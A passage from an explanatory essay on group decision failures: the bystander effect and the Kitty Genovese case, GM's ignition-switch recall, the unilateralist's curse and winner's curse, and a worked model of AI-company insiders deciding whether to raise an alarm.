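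Someone may read a situation correctly and still stay silent because she fears that a false alarm would embarrass her in front of the others. In the volunteer's dilemma, this embarrassment is a private cost of acting, and it may rise with the size of the audience. Her fear isn't free riding, because she could feel it just as strongly if she knew that nobody else would speak. Making false alarms less embarrassing would help her directly.

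The seizure experiment comes closest to isolating diffusion of responsibility. The students couldn't see or hear how other listeners were reacting, so they couldn't mistake others' calm for a sign that nothing was wrong. They might still have felt foolish in front of the experimenter, but that was equally true of students who believed they were the only listener. In the smoke experiment, pluralistic ignorance and embarrassment are hard to tell apart, because a participant who stays seated may think the smoke is harmless or may fear being the only one to make a fuss.

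Darley, Teger and Lewis reported in 1973 that being able to communicate protected groups against the bystander effect. This fits the explanation that bystanders misread one another, but people who can communicate can also agree on who will go for help.

### What happened to Kitty Genovese

Darley and Latané began their paper with the murder of Kitty Genovese, whom Winston Moseley killed in the Kew Gardens district of New York in March 1964. Two weeks later the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched him attack her three times over more than half an hour, and that none of them had phoned the police during the assault. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) checked this account against trial transcripts, other legal documents and the research of Joseph De May, a local lawyer and historian, and found that the evidence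 did not support it.

Five witnesses from the apartments overlooking the street testified. Three had seen Genovese and Moseley together, but none of the three reported seeing the stabbing. One saw two people standing close together, "not fighting or anything", and went back to bed. Another shouted at Moseley and scared him off. Genovese then got up and walked unsteadily round the corner of the building, out of these witnesses' sight. Moseley's second and last attack took place in a stairwell, where only one known witness could have seen it. Genovese was still alive when the police arrived.

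Some bystanders did less than they could have. An assistant district attorney at the time said that about half a dozen people had seen what was going on and could have been used as witnesses, but that more than 38 might have heard the screams. He also said that the prosecution had left out two witnesses because their "horrible conduct" might have distracted the jury. Decades later, some residents claimed that they or their relatives had called the police after the first attack, and one man swore in an affidavit that his father had done so, but Manning and colleagues do not treat these accounts as conclusive.

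Several of the witnesses seem to have been unsure what they were seeing. A person who sees an attacker run away and the victim get to her feet may reasonably think the danger is over. Such a witness has misread the event itself rather than the other witnesses' silence, so failing to act is neither free riding nor pluralistic ignorance.

The error in the newspaper story doesn't undermine the experiments, which have their own data, and Manning and colleagues say so. According to Macmillan Learning (2014), Latané has replied that the exact number of witnesses is a truth with a small "t". Manning and colleagues object to the story's influence. All ten popular textbooks they examined told it, and they argue that it led psychologists to see groups as an obstacle to helping and to neglect how groups make help more likely.

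### Danger, cameras and the victim's chances

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help when others were present. The overall effect was −0.35 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people vary. If half of all people would help when alone, an effect of this size would leave roughly 36 per cent helping when others were present, assuming that readiness to help follows a bell curve. This difference is much smaller than the one in the smoke experiment.

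The effect was weaker in emergencies that people perceived as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when the risk of helping was physical. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were real participants instead of passive confederates, and when they weren't strangers. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, become more agitated and so help more. Other bystanders can also provide physical support. In the terms used earlier, danger makes pluralistic ignorance less likely, and other bystanders can lower the private cost of stepping in.

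In an earlier experiment by Fischer and others, described in The Psychologist, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help her, but only 6 per cent of those who had company did. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. The greater danger hardly changed how often people helped when they were alone, but it made those with company almost as likely to help.

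Some later writers go further than this evidence allows. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of the people who watched a police officer kill Floyd in Minneapolis, cites the meta-analysis as showing that the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. In their summary, Fischer and colleagues say that danger weakened the effect, and that it was absent or reversed only in certain dangerous situations. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence* found 17 studies that looked at the presence of other bystanders, and their results conflicted on whether it discouraged or encouraged intervention.

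None of these experiments can show how often real victims get help. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, studied that question using street camera recordings from Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. They selected 219 clips of public conflicts, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence, and counted the bystanders who tried to calm things down or help a victim. At least one bystander did so in 90.9 per cent of the clips. The rate did not differ significantly between the three cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public.

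In an average clip, just under four of about 16 bystanders intervened, but victims usually got help. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6. The study did not test whether each bystander became less willing to intervene as the crowd grew. Its results are compatible with such a bystander effect if the additional people more than made up for it.

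The 90.9 per cent figure depends on a broad definition of help, which included pacifying gestures, a hand on someone's arm and consoling a victim afterwards. Everyone except the two people in the original dispute counted as a bystander, including friends of either side. The cameras were in business and entertainment districts, and PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* adds that some bystanders may have been drinking, which could have affected how they judged the risk.

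Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that a crowd will usually stand and watch. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research that uses such recordings, concludes that getting bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies. But a street fight is loud and everyone nearby can see it. Office colleagues know one another, which should make them readier to help, but they may have to interpret an ambiguous test report about a danger to people they will never meet.

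### The ignition switch at General Motors

General Motors sold the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of "run" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM opened an engineering inquiry into the stalling in November 2004 and closed it a few months later without changing the switch. It did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014. The company at first linked 13 deaths to the defect, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124.

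GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch Recalls* (2014) drew on interviews with more than 230 people. He found that the most senior executives had not known of the defect, but his law firm had worked for GM before, so that finding calls for some caution. His account of what went wrong lower in the company is detailed and critical.

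The Valukas report on General Motors' faulty ignition switches contains much evidence of diffusion of responsibility. The problem passed through a long series of committees. Witnesses repeatedly told Valukas that they had raised it or proposed a solution, but that the solution got no further than one of these committees. He could not identify anyone who had clearly been in charge of the decision. Employees had names for this kind of behavior. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outwards at others to show that someone else was responsible. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out.

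For years, though, most of those involved classed the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, and did not think they were leaving a deadly defect for someone else to deal with. GM had designed the airbags to switch off with the ignition, but the people who handled the complaints did not link the stalling to the airbag failures. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal crash suggested that the position of the ignition switch might explain why the airbags had failed. GM had a copy of his report, but its own investigators took years to reach the same conclusion.

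This only partly resembles pluralistic ignorance, in which people are privately worried but take their colleagues' calm as a sign that they shouldn't be. Valukas mostly describes people who weren't worried enough because they had misunderstood how the car worked. Learning one another's private opinions would not have corrected the misunderstanding, but bringing together the engineers who understood the airbags and those who understood the switch might have.

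Some GM employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want them to, yet no witness could name a lawyer who had given that instruction. People seem to have followed a rule because everyone else appeared to be following it. This helps explain why GM kept poor records of the ignition switch problem, but it doesn't show that anyone concealed a private fear about the switch.

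There is some evidence of fear at GM, though of losing a job rather than of looking foolish. One employee told Valukas that he had been reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. GM also trained staff to avoid certain words in writing. They were to write that a part "does not perform to design", for example, instead of calling it a defect, which made warnings less likely to alarm readers. The fear of losing a job is a private cost of the kind included in the volunteer's dilemma, but one man's testimony cannot show how many of his colleagues shared it.

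The case differs from the volunteer's dilemma in a more basic way. One call is enough in the power cut, but GM did not fix the problem when people reported it. Engineers filed reports, customers complained, and journalists who tested the Cobalt wrote about the stalling in 2005. GM responded that year by telling dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. Reporting the problem to a committee took little effort and achieved little. To get the cars off the road, somebody had to keep pressing until the company accepted that the cars had a safety defect, which was much harder than making the first report.

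By the end, some GM employees knew what the defect could do, so ignorance cannot explain the last two years of delay. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a deadly safety defect to the regulator from the spring of 2012 until February 2014.

The bystander mechanisms also cannot explain one of the most damaging acts in the story. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version without giving it a new part number, so investigators who later compared crashes across model years could not understand why the newer cars seemed free of the problem. The engineer told Valukas that he did not remember making the change. The change came to light in 2013, after an expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took apart old and new switches and compared them.

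## The unilateralist's curse: why more potential actors mean more mistakes

A power cut is slightly less likely to be reported on a long street than on a short one, because households leave the call to each other. But when acting is easy and the only doubt is whether it would do good, having more people able to act makes it more likely that somebody will, even when nobody should.

### How independent errors add up

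In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, any one of N people can take a step alone, such as publishing the HIV finding. The step has a true value V, which is positive if it does good overall and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows V, but each person has an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and acts if that estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and V is the same whoever acts.

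Let F(x) be the probability that a person's error is below x. If V is negative, she acts wrongly when her error is larger than −V, because that is what it takes to lift her estimate above zero. So:

One given person acts wrongly: 1 − F(−V)

All N people hold back: F(−V)^N

At least one of N acts wrongly: 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and 1. Then F(1) is 0.841, and a single person takes the harmful step about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the probability that all hold back is 0.841⁴, or about 0.50, so the group does harm about half the time. The table gives the same calculation for a worse step and for a good one.

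| People able to act | Harmful step taken (V = −1) | Very harmful step taken (V = −2) | Good step missed (V = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | almost never |
| 100 | almost always | 90% | almost never |

A group misses a good step only if every member underestimates it, so extra members make that mistake less likely. But a single overestimate is enough for the group to take a harmful step. As the group grows, the chance of failure in the volunteer's dilemma levels off at the ratio of cost to benefit, whereas here the chance of harm keeps rising towards certainty. Bostrom and colleagues prove this for any distribution of errors, except where even the largest possible error could not make the step look good.

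Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, but the group acts on its highest estimate rather than its average estimate, which would be close to V. Among four people, the largest overestimate is about 1 on average, just enough to make a step worth −1 look neutral. Among a hundred people, it is about 2.5.

Real people may also be too optimistic. This makes the curse worse, but it is a separate problem because it could lead to harm even if only one person were able to act. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about organisations that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, adds two complications. People tend to overrate their own ideas, and those who most often misjudge plans may also carry them out worst, in which case V does depend on who acts.

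This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If everybody made the same error, a hundred people would behave like one, and they would take the step worth −1 only 16 per cent of the time. For colleagues who read the same reports and talk to each other, the chance is somewhere between that of one person and that of a hundred independent people.

Real cases that fit the model are hard to find. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, saying that a few could do little harm. They became the country's most hated pest. Bostrom and colleagues point out that many people could have imported rabbits, but they do not show that anyone else considered it and decided against it. The case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat fits better. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and an explosion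 of unprecedented power. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

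### The winner's curse

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse, an auction problem that follows the same arithmetic. Suppose ten firms bid for an item worth 100 to any of them, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate averages about 115, so if every firm bids its estimate, the winner pays about 15 too much. With more bidders, the winner would overpay by even more.

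A careful bidder avoids this by estimating the item's likely value *if she wins*, since winning would mean that nine other firms thought it was worth less than she did. She then bids below her own estimate, which economists call bid shading. In theory, rational bidders do this and the winner's curse disappears.

In the laboratory, people often fail to make this sort of adjustment. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with an experiment that Holt and Sherman published in 1994. Participants made offers to a seller who knew what the item was worth, so her acceptance was a sign that it was not worth much. The best offer was about 3, and the average offer was 3.78. In a second version, overlooking this sign should have led people to offer too little, because a higher offer would have brought in better items. The best offer was about 1, and the average was 0.74. In a third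 version, where the oversight should have made no difference, the best offer was about 2 and the average was 2.03.

These people seem to have ignored what they could learn from the other side's decision, rather than simply being too eager to buy. The same mistake is behind the unilateralist's curse. The offers in the first two versions were even further from the best ones than complete neglect of this information would predict (3.56 and 0.81), so something else may also have affected them.

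### A higher bar for acting

The counterpart of bid shading is to act only when one's estimate exceeds some threshold above zero. To calculate the threshold, Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step's value, before anyone looks into it, follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The errors have the same spread as before. One person alone should act on any positive estimate. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1.

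For a step worth −1, a bar of 1 lowers the chance that at least one of four people takes it from 50 per cent to 9 per cent. The four also miss a step worth +1 about 6 per cent of the time, when before they almost never did. Under these assumptions, the bar still does more good than harm. Over the whole range of steps, one person deciding alone adds 0.28 to the common good on average, measured on the same scale as V, while four people who act on any positive estimate add only 0.23. With a bar of 1, the four do better than one person, adding 0.33 without ever speaking to each other. Somebody who always knew V would add 0.40.

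The figures 0.54 and 1 depend on how large people's errors are compared with the differences between steps, on how many people could act, and on everyone using the same threshold, so they don't carry over directly to real decisions.

### Reasoning from the decisive case

The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse arises only if each altruist acts on her own impression and thinks no further, which a rational person would not do. People usually describe the curse as affecting any group of altruists who can act alone. The post applies an argument about juries from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998). If a conviction needs a unanimous vote, one juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror who privately doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that in this case the others must have seen something, and vote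 to convict as well. Under a unanimity rule, this reasoning can lead juries to convict many innocent people, and larger juries can convict more of them.

The argument carries over to the HIV laboratory. Suppose publication is as likely to be good as bad, and each of five scientists has a yes-or-no impression that is right 75 per cent of the time. One of them thinks it would be good. If a colleague is going to publish anyway, her own choice changes nothing, so she should consider only the decisive case, in which all four colleagues stay silent. If they act on their impressions, their silence means that all four think publication would be bad. Her yes cancels one no, and three are left over. Each of those makes harm three times as likely relative to benefit, so the odds are 27 to 1 against publishing. In general, with n scientists who are each right with probability p, the chance that publication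 is good is:

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n−2))

With three or more scientists, this is always below a half, so she should keep quiet even though she thinks publication would be good and has heard nothing from anyone else.

But if all five scientists follow this reasoning, they all stay silent whatever they think, and she learns nothing from the others' silence. Her only evidence is then her own impression, which is right 75 per cent of the time, so she should publish. A mixed equilibrium resolves this loop. A scientist who thinks publication is bad stays silent, and one who thinks it is good publishes with a probability low enough that the others' silence exactly offsets her own impression. That probability is 43 per cent for five scientists and about 15 per cent for fifteen.

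Someone who only wants the best result loses nothing by leaving her choice to chance, since at these probabilities publishing and keeping quiet are equally good on average. As Armstrong showed in his 2012 report, any one member of the group could stop randomising without making the expected result worse, but if they all stopped, the group would be back where it started.

The next table uses the post's formulas and assumes that impressions are right 75 per cent of the time and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

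| Scientists | Harmful paper published: each acts on her impression | Harmful paper published: equilibrium | Good paper withheld: each acts on her impression | Good paper withheld: equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 76% | 43% | 0.1% | 14% |
| 15 | 99% | 43% | almost never | 18% |
| Very many | almost always | 42% | almost never | 19% |

Rational scientists avoid the worst of the curse, because the chance of a harmful publication no longer climbs towards certainty as their number grows, but the post calls them "still rather lousy". Fifteen of them make the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one scientist deciding alone and less than 2 per cent for a majority vote among the fifteen.

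A group can also be too cautious. If wrongly publishing is rather worse than wrongly withholding, so that the scientists want to be 70 per cent sure a paper is good before publishing it, a very large group publishes a harmful paper only 12 per cent of the time but withholds a good one 69 per cent of the time.

Four careful people did better than one in the bell-curve model, but fifteen careful scientists do worse than one here because their evidence comes in only one strength. None of them can ever be sure enough to outweigh fourteen silent colleagues, so the group has to rely on chance. With bell-curve errors, someone occasionally gets a reading high enough to justify acting even though everyone else has held back. So a person in the decisive case needs to know how strong her evidence is compared with what her colleagues are likely to have seen, not just that her conclusion differs from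 theirs.

Bostrom and colleagues had conceded most of this. Their 2016 paper explains that sufficiently rational people could manage the curse without communicating, by asking what the action would be worth if their own estimate of its value were the highest in the group. A footnote in the 2013 working paper gives the example of people whose evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, who should act on it with a probability that falls as the group grows. The post says that the original result is correct and that it is not offering a rebuttal. The disagreement is over whether people can and do reason this way. Bostrom and colleagues think the calculation is usually beyond us, because it requires estimating how many others could act and putting a number on the value of each outcome. They also doubt that people start from the same assumptions. The post says that its argument does not require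 identical starting points, and that people sometimes do reason this way.

The evidence for that last claim is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put people in mock juries of three or six. When a conviction had to be unanimous, a large fraction of them voted to convict against their own private evidence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, though the juries' verdicts matched the theory less well. The post also cites a 2003 study of federal auctions in which firms' bidding was impressively rational. But firms that bid repeatedly find out when they have paid too much, whereas someone deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery will probably face the choice only once. The essay on digital minds mentions evidence that people in policy, AI research, medicine and law reason in ways that lead to the curse.

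Reasoning from the decisive case can also produce far too much confidence. In that essay's main example, ten organisations each judge correctly 90 per cent of the time whether a campaign would help their cause. If all ten act on their own judgement, there is only a 35 per cent chance that none of them launches a harmful campaign. Suppose that one organisation favours the campaign and the other nine have decided against it. By the formula above, the odds that the nine are right are about 43 million to 1, which is not believable for a question of political strategy. The formula assumes that the nine judged independently. If they all took their view from the same adviser, the odds are even, because there is only one independent judgement on each side. The others' inaction is also evidence only if they have considered acting and feel free to do so.

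### The principle of conformity

Most people will not do this mathematics, so Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity does not require it. Under the principle, people acting for the common good should reduce their willingness to take or block a step alone by the amount that would cancel the curse if everyone did the same.

The principle does not specify how to achieve this. People might share their evidence and arguments first, though that doesn't help if the dispute is over whether to share the information at all. They might raise their own bar for acting, as above. Or they might defer to the group, through a law, a vote or a single appointed decider, while still thinking the group is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this last approach as "comply in action, defy in thought".

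Going along with a group's decision while keeping one's own opinion has an advantage over changing one's mind. A reader's comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* advises people to form their opinions independently but act together, because agreement is more informative when people have reached it separately. If the members of a group adjust their opinions to match one another, the group soon has only one opinion to consult.

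### The objection from history

Many people we now admire did what most of their contemporaries thought wrong, and they might not have acted if they had followed the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and in the working paper they called the implication for Galileo "embarrassing".

They offer several replies. One is that we may remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the more numerous ones who did damage. This is possible, but they don't count either group. Another reply, which appears only in the working paper, is that acting alone may have been a bad bet that happened to succeed. A bad bet seems unlikely to keep succeeding for centuries, but they suggest that all those separate decisions may have been one large bet on science and innovation, which succeeded.

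Bostrom and colleagues' most important reply is that other pressures have held people back. Scholars in the past were perhaps much too deferential to authority, and the curse may have partly offset this, bringing them closer to the right amount of independence. But this reply also limits the principle. If dissenters were merely lucky, people today should adopt it, but if the curse was correcting for excessive deference, they should adopt it only where that deference has gone. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the principle could do harm in a group that is still too deferential, and compare this to putting a fine new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other.

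Using the earlier numbers, suppose that fear of punishment already stops each of four people from acting unless her estimate is above 1. They are then exactly as cautious as they should be, though for the wrong reason. If they now read about the curse and raise the threshold to 2, they will miss a step worth +1 half the time instead of 6 per cent of the time, which is as bad as the curse itself, but in the opposite direction.

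In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (2020), David Hornbein argues that most groups are in this position because people conform by reflex, they are loyal to their friends, and institutions punish dissent with anything from prison to a missed promotion. He complains that people bring up the curse mainly to stop others from acting. He thinks the dangers are already well understood where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, and that those who want restraint should argue from the specific harm they foresee.

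His examples are weaker than his argument. He lists Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The people who would have stopped them were not fellow altruists who disagreed about the common good, so their opposition was no evidence that the rescues were a mistake. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983, did not overrule a group of peers who had studied the same warning and disagreed. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, comes closest, since his colleagues were also trying to cure people and had judged his idea and rejected it. But he could not act for all of them, and they went on without washing their hands. These cases show that a majority can be badly wrong, which nobody disputes, but we learn little from them about what happens when any one of many well-meaning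 people can act for the whole group.

Hornbein's point about existing pressures does not depend on the examples, but he and Bostrom and colleagues disagree about how strong those pressures are. Bostrom and colleagues think that science since the Enlightenment has come to reward independence with prizes and credit for being first, so little bias against acting alone may remain there. Hornbein thinks the pressures to conform will last as long as the human condition does. Neither side measures these pressures. They could both be right about different settings, and Bostrom and colleagues say that the balance varies by setting.

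The working paper includes another objection to the principle of conformity, which the published article leaves out. The principle can help a group stay united, which makes the group more effective even when its aims are harmful. For example, if any boss in a criminal cartel could wreck it by leaving, the rest of society would be better off if the bosses never learned of the principle.

### Where a mistake can still be caught

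Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, says that the argument has "the advantage of being true" and asks when it matters in practice. He thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A single city could probably afford to cool the planet by putting sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but it is hard to imagine one doing so against the rest of the world's wishes, because countries are used to settling such matters through long negotiations. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the later stages of testing, which exist to catch them. An entrepreneur whose idea most people think worthless will probably fail, but the economy benefits when many people try.

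In the last two cases, one person's act doesn't settle the matter, because someone can later reject the drug and customers can ignore the product. The curse is a serious danger only when nothing can stop one person's mistake from taking effect, and it is worst when nobody can undo the harm. The digital minds essay similarly allows that acting alone can be good when the possible harm is small and easy to reverse, or when the person who acts bears the burden and everyone else benefits, as with a caller in the power cut.

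Armstrong names three areas where the usual protections are missing. One is under-regulated industry, such as the leaded petrol industry of the 1920s, when governments had little ability to control pollution. Another is new technology, for which rules seldom exist in advance. The third is tail risk, a small chance of an extreme disaster. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He wrote in 2016 that future artificial intelligence, though not the systems of that time, would belong to all three.

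People's estimates also differ most on tail risks, because there are few past disasters to learn from and everyone must rely on a theoretical model. In the example with four people and a step worth −1, doubling the standard deviation of their errors raises the chance that at least one of them acts from 50 per cent to 77 per cent.

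## One model that produces both failures

A group does too little in the volunteer's dilemma and too much in the unilateralist's curse. These opposite results have different causes, so the two problems are not mirror images. The exact reverse of the curse is a situation in which a step needs everyone, so any one person can stop it.

### When one person can block a good step

In a spoiler case, any member of a group can block a step that needs all of them. Bostrom and colleagues introduce these cases with a story from Norse mythology. Hel, who ruled the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world, living or dead, wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr remained in the underworld. Other examples are a treaty that every signatory must ratify and a committee that cannot meet unless everyone attends.

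They describe these cases as equivalent to the original curse "with merely the sign reversed". The most pessimistic member decides for the group, instead of the most optimistic, and in the bell-curve example the chance of a mistake is the same. If any of five people can take a step worth −1, at least one of them does so 58 per cent of the time. If each of the five can instead veto a step worth +1, and does so whenever her own estimate is below zero, at least one of them blocks it 58 per cent of the time.

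Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has a veto. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes presumably serve a country's own interests. Others may reflect honest disagreement about the common good, and only those fit the model.

The remedy also reverses for someone with a veto. She should ask what the step would be worth if she were the most pessimistic member and everyone else wanted to go ahead. Under the assumptions used earlier, each of two veto-holders should block a step only if her estimate is below −0.54, and each of four only if it is below −1. The jurors studied by Feddersen and Pesendorfer are in a spoiler case because any one of them can block a conviction, so their reasoning applies in reverse to the scientists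 with the HIV finding.

An attempt to restrain someone else can itself be a spoiler. *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse* applies the idea to objections that silence a speaker. If one objector is enough, the most alarmed person decides what everyone else may hear. The discussion there also covers problems with leaving the matter to readers' votes. Readers can vote a harmful post down, but that does not undo the publication of someone's private details. An expert may also recognise an information hazard, a risk from the spread of true information, that other readers miss. To persuade them she has to explain the danger, which can look very much like trying to silence the author.

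### Why the dilemma has a different cause

The power cut is not a spoiler case, because if one household doesn't call, another still can. The street stays dark only if every household leaves the call to the others. Nobody objects to the call, so taking away people's power to object would change nothing.

| | What the step needs | Why the group goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateralist's curse | One person to act | Somebody overestimates the step | A harmful step goes ahead |
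| Spoiler case | Everyone's cooperation | Somebody underestimates the step | A good step fails |
| Volunteer's dilemma | One person to act | Each leaves the private cost to others | A good step fails |

Bostrom and colleagues assume in their model that acting costs the actor nothing. Under that assumption, they are right that a good initiative will very probably go ahead even if one or two people are too cautious, because somebody else will act. This no longer holds once there is a private cost. In the earlier example, all ten households knew that a call was worth making, but in equilibrium nobody made one almost 17 per cent of the time.

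They also call the curse, in a sense, the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about people who are each more likely to be right than wrong and who make independent errors. As such a group grows, its average judgement tends to get closer to the truth. But the same large group can be dangerous if its most extreme opinion, rather than its average one, decides what happens.

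### The unilateralist's gift

Another supposed opposite of the curse is the "unilateralist's gift", a term from an online forum for situations in which someone acting alone makes others better off. Open-source software is the standard example. Anyone can write a better program and publish it for others to use, but one person can't easily make everybody's software worse, because people can ignore a bad program.

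The gift concerns how one person's action benefits others, whereas the volunteer's dilemma concerns whether anyone will take the trouble to act. A programmer who enjoys the work or wants the reputation may produce the gift without facing a dilemma. But if the work is tedious and each user hopes another will do it, the same program may never be written. The person who coined the term accepts that useful software remains in short supply because writing it well is expensive.

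The two also differ in the value of a second contribution. A second call to the electricity company achieves nothing, but a second program may suit some people better than the first. The gift also relies on users being able to reject mistakes, which neither a phone call nor a leaked secret requires. A leak is easy to make and may do great good, but nobody can decline it, so it can produce the gift or the curse depending on what it reveals.

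### Ten insiders and one alarm

The model below can produce both failures. It is an original illustration, not a published result. It extends the calculation in *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* by adding a private loss for whoever acts, so people can be both unsure whether acting would help and reluctant to be the one who acts.

Ten insiders at an AI company could each raise an alarm about a new system. The alarm is equally likely to be warranted or unwarranted. Each insider has seen her own evidence, which is either worrying or reassuring and is right 75 per cent of the time. A warranted alarm is worth +1 to each of them and an unwarranted one −1, however many people raise it. If nobody speaks, everyone gets 0. Anyone who speaks also loses c. All ten decide at the same time, without talking to each other.

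Suppose that insiders with reassuring evidence stay silent and those with worrying evidence speak with probability s. If the alarm is warranted, each insider has a 0.75 chance of seeing worrying evidence, so she speaks with probability 0.75s. If it is unwarranted, that chance is 0.25, so she speaks with probability 0.25s. An insider's nine colleagues therefore all stay silent with probability (1 − 0.75s)^9 when the alarm is warranted and (1 − 0.25s)^9 when it is not.

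A worried insider thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the alarm is warranted. Her choice affects the outcome only in the decisive case, when the other nine are silent. What she can expect to gain by speaking, before subtracting her cost, is therefore:

0.75 × (1 − 0.75s)^9 − 0.25 × (1 − 0.25s)^9

In a mixed equilibrium this equals c.

Under the best common rule for the group, the same expression equals c/10, because an alarm affects all ten insiders but only the speaker bears c. When c is zero, the two conditions are identical, as Armstrong's proof implies for people with the same goals. When c is positive, each insider would prefer to speak less often than the rule requires.

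| How the insiders behave | Cost of speaking | A worried insider speaks | Alarm raised when warranted | Alarm raised when unwarranted | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows her own evidence | 0 | 100% | almost 100% | 94% | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 22% | 83% | 43% | 0.20 |
| Equilibrium | 0.2 | 9% | 50% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Best common rule | 0.2 | 20% | 80% | 40% | 0.18 |

When all ten follow their own evidence, the result is the unilateralist's curse. Even if nothing is wrong, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one of them sees something worrying, and one is enough to raise the alarm. The group gains almost nothing from being able to raise alarms. If speaking also meant losing 0.2, the average payoff would be −0.07, and the insiders would do better if they all kept quiet.

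In the equilibrium where speaking carries no penalty, the insiders have the same evidence and goals, but now each considers what her colleagues' silence would mean. False alarms fall by more than half, though the group also misses 17 per cent of warranted alarms. Free riding cannot explain these misses, since nobody has anything to lose by speaking. The insiders stay quiet because they are unsure, and they balance false alarms against missed ones as well as they can without talking to one another.

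With a cost of 0.2, the volunteer's dilemma appears, and the insiders now miss half of all warranted alarms. The best common rule would miss only a fifth. The difference of 30 percentage points arises because each insider weighs her cost against her own share of the benefit. Free riding also halves the number of false alarms compared with that rule, but the average payoff is lower, so having fewer false alarms does not make up for the additional missed warnings.

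If the cost reaches 0.5, the model is no longer a volunteer's dilemma. For a worried insider, an alarm is worth 0.5 on average (0.75 − 0.25), so at that cost she gains nothing by speaking, even if she is certain nobody else will.

The cost of speaking also affects how much a worried insider can learn from her colleagues' silence. If speaking were free and she learned that all nine colleagues had stayed silent, she would lower her estimate of the probability that the alarm is warranted from 75 to 50 per cent. If speaking cost 0.2, she would lower it only to 66 per cent, because her colleagues would seldom speak whatever they had seen.

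### Two mistakes that can cancel out

Members of a group can make two mistakes at once. They can ignore what they could learn from others' inaction, which leads to the unilateralist's curse, and they can rely on others to act, which leads to the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose the insiders know how often their colleagues speak but treat this as unrelated to whether the alarm is warranted. People in Holt and Sherman's experiment made a similar mistake when they overlooked what a seller's acceptance revealed. If speaking lowers an insider's payoff by 0.2 and an alarm seems to be worth 0.5, a worried insider will speak when there is at least a 40 per cent chance that nobody else will. A household in the power cut reasons the same way. The next table compares insiders who overlook what they could infer from silence with insiders who take it into account. Each cell gives, in order, the chance of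 an alarm when it is warranted, the chance when it is not, and the average payoff.

| Cost of speaking | Overlooking what silence means | Taking it into account |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100%, 94%; payoff 0.03 | 83%, 43%; payoff 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 99%, 71%; payoff 0.13 | 75%, 35%; payoff 0.19 |
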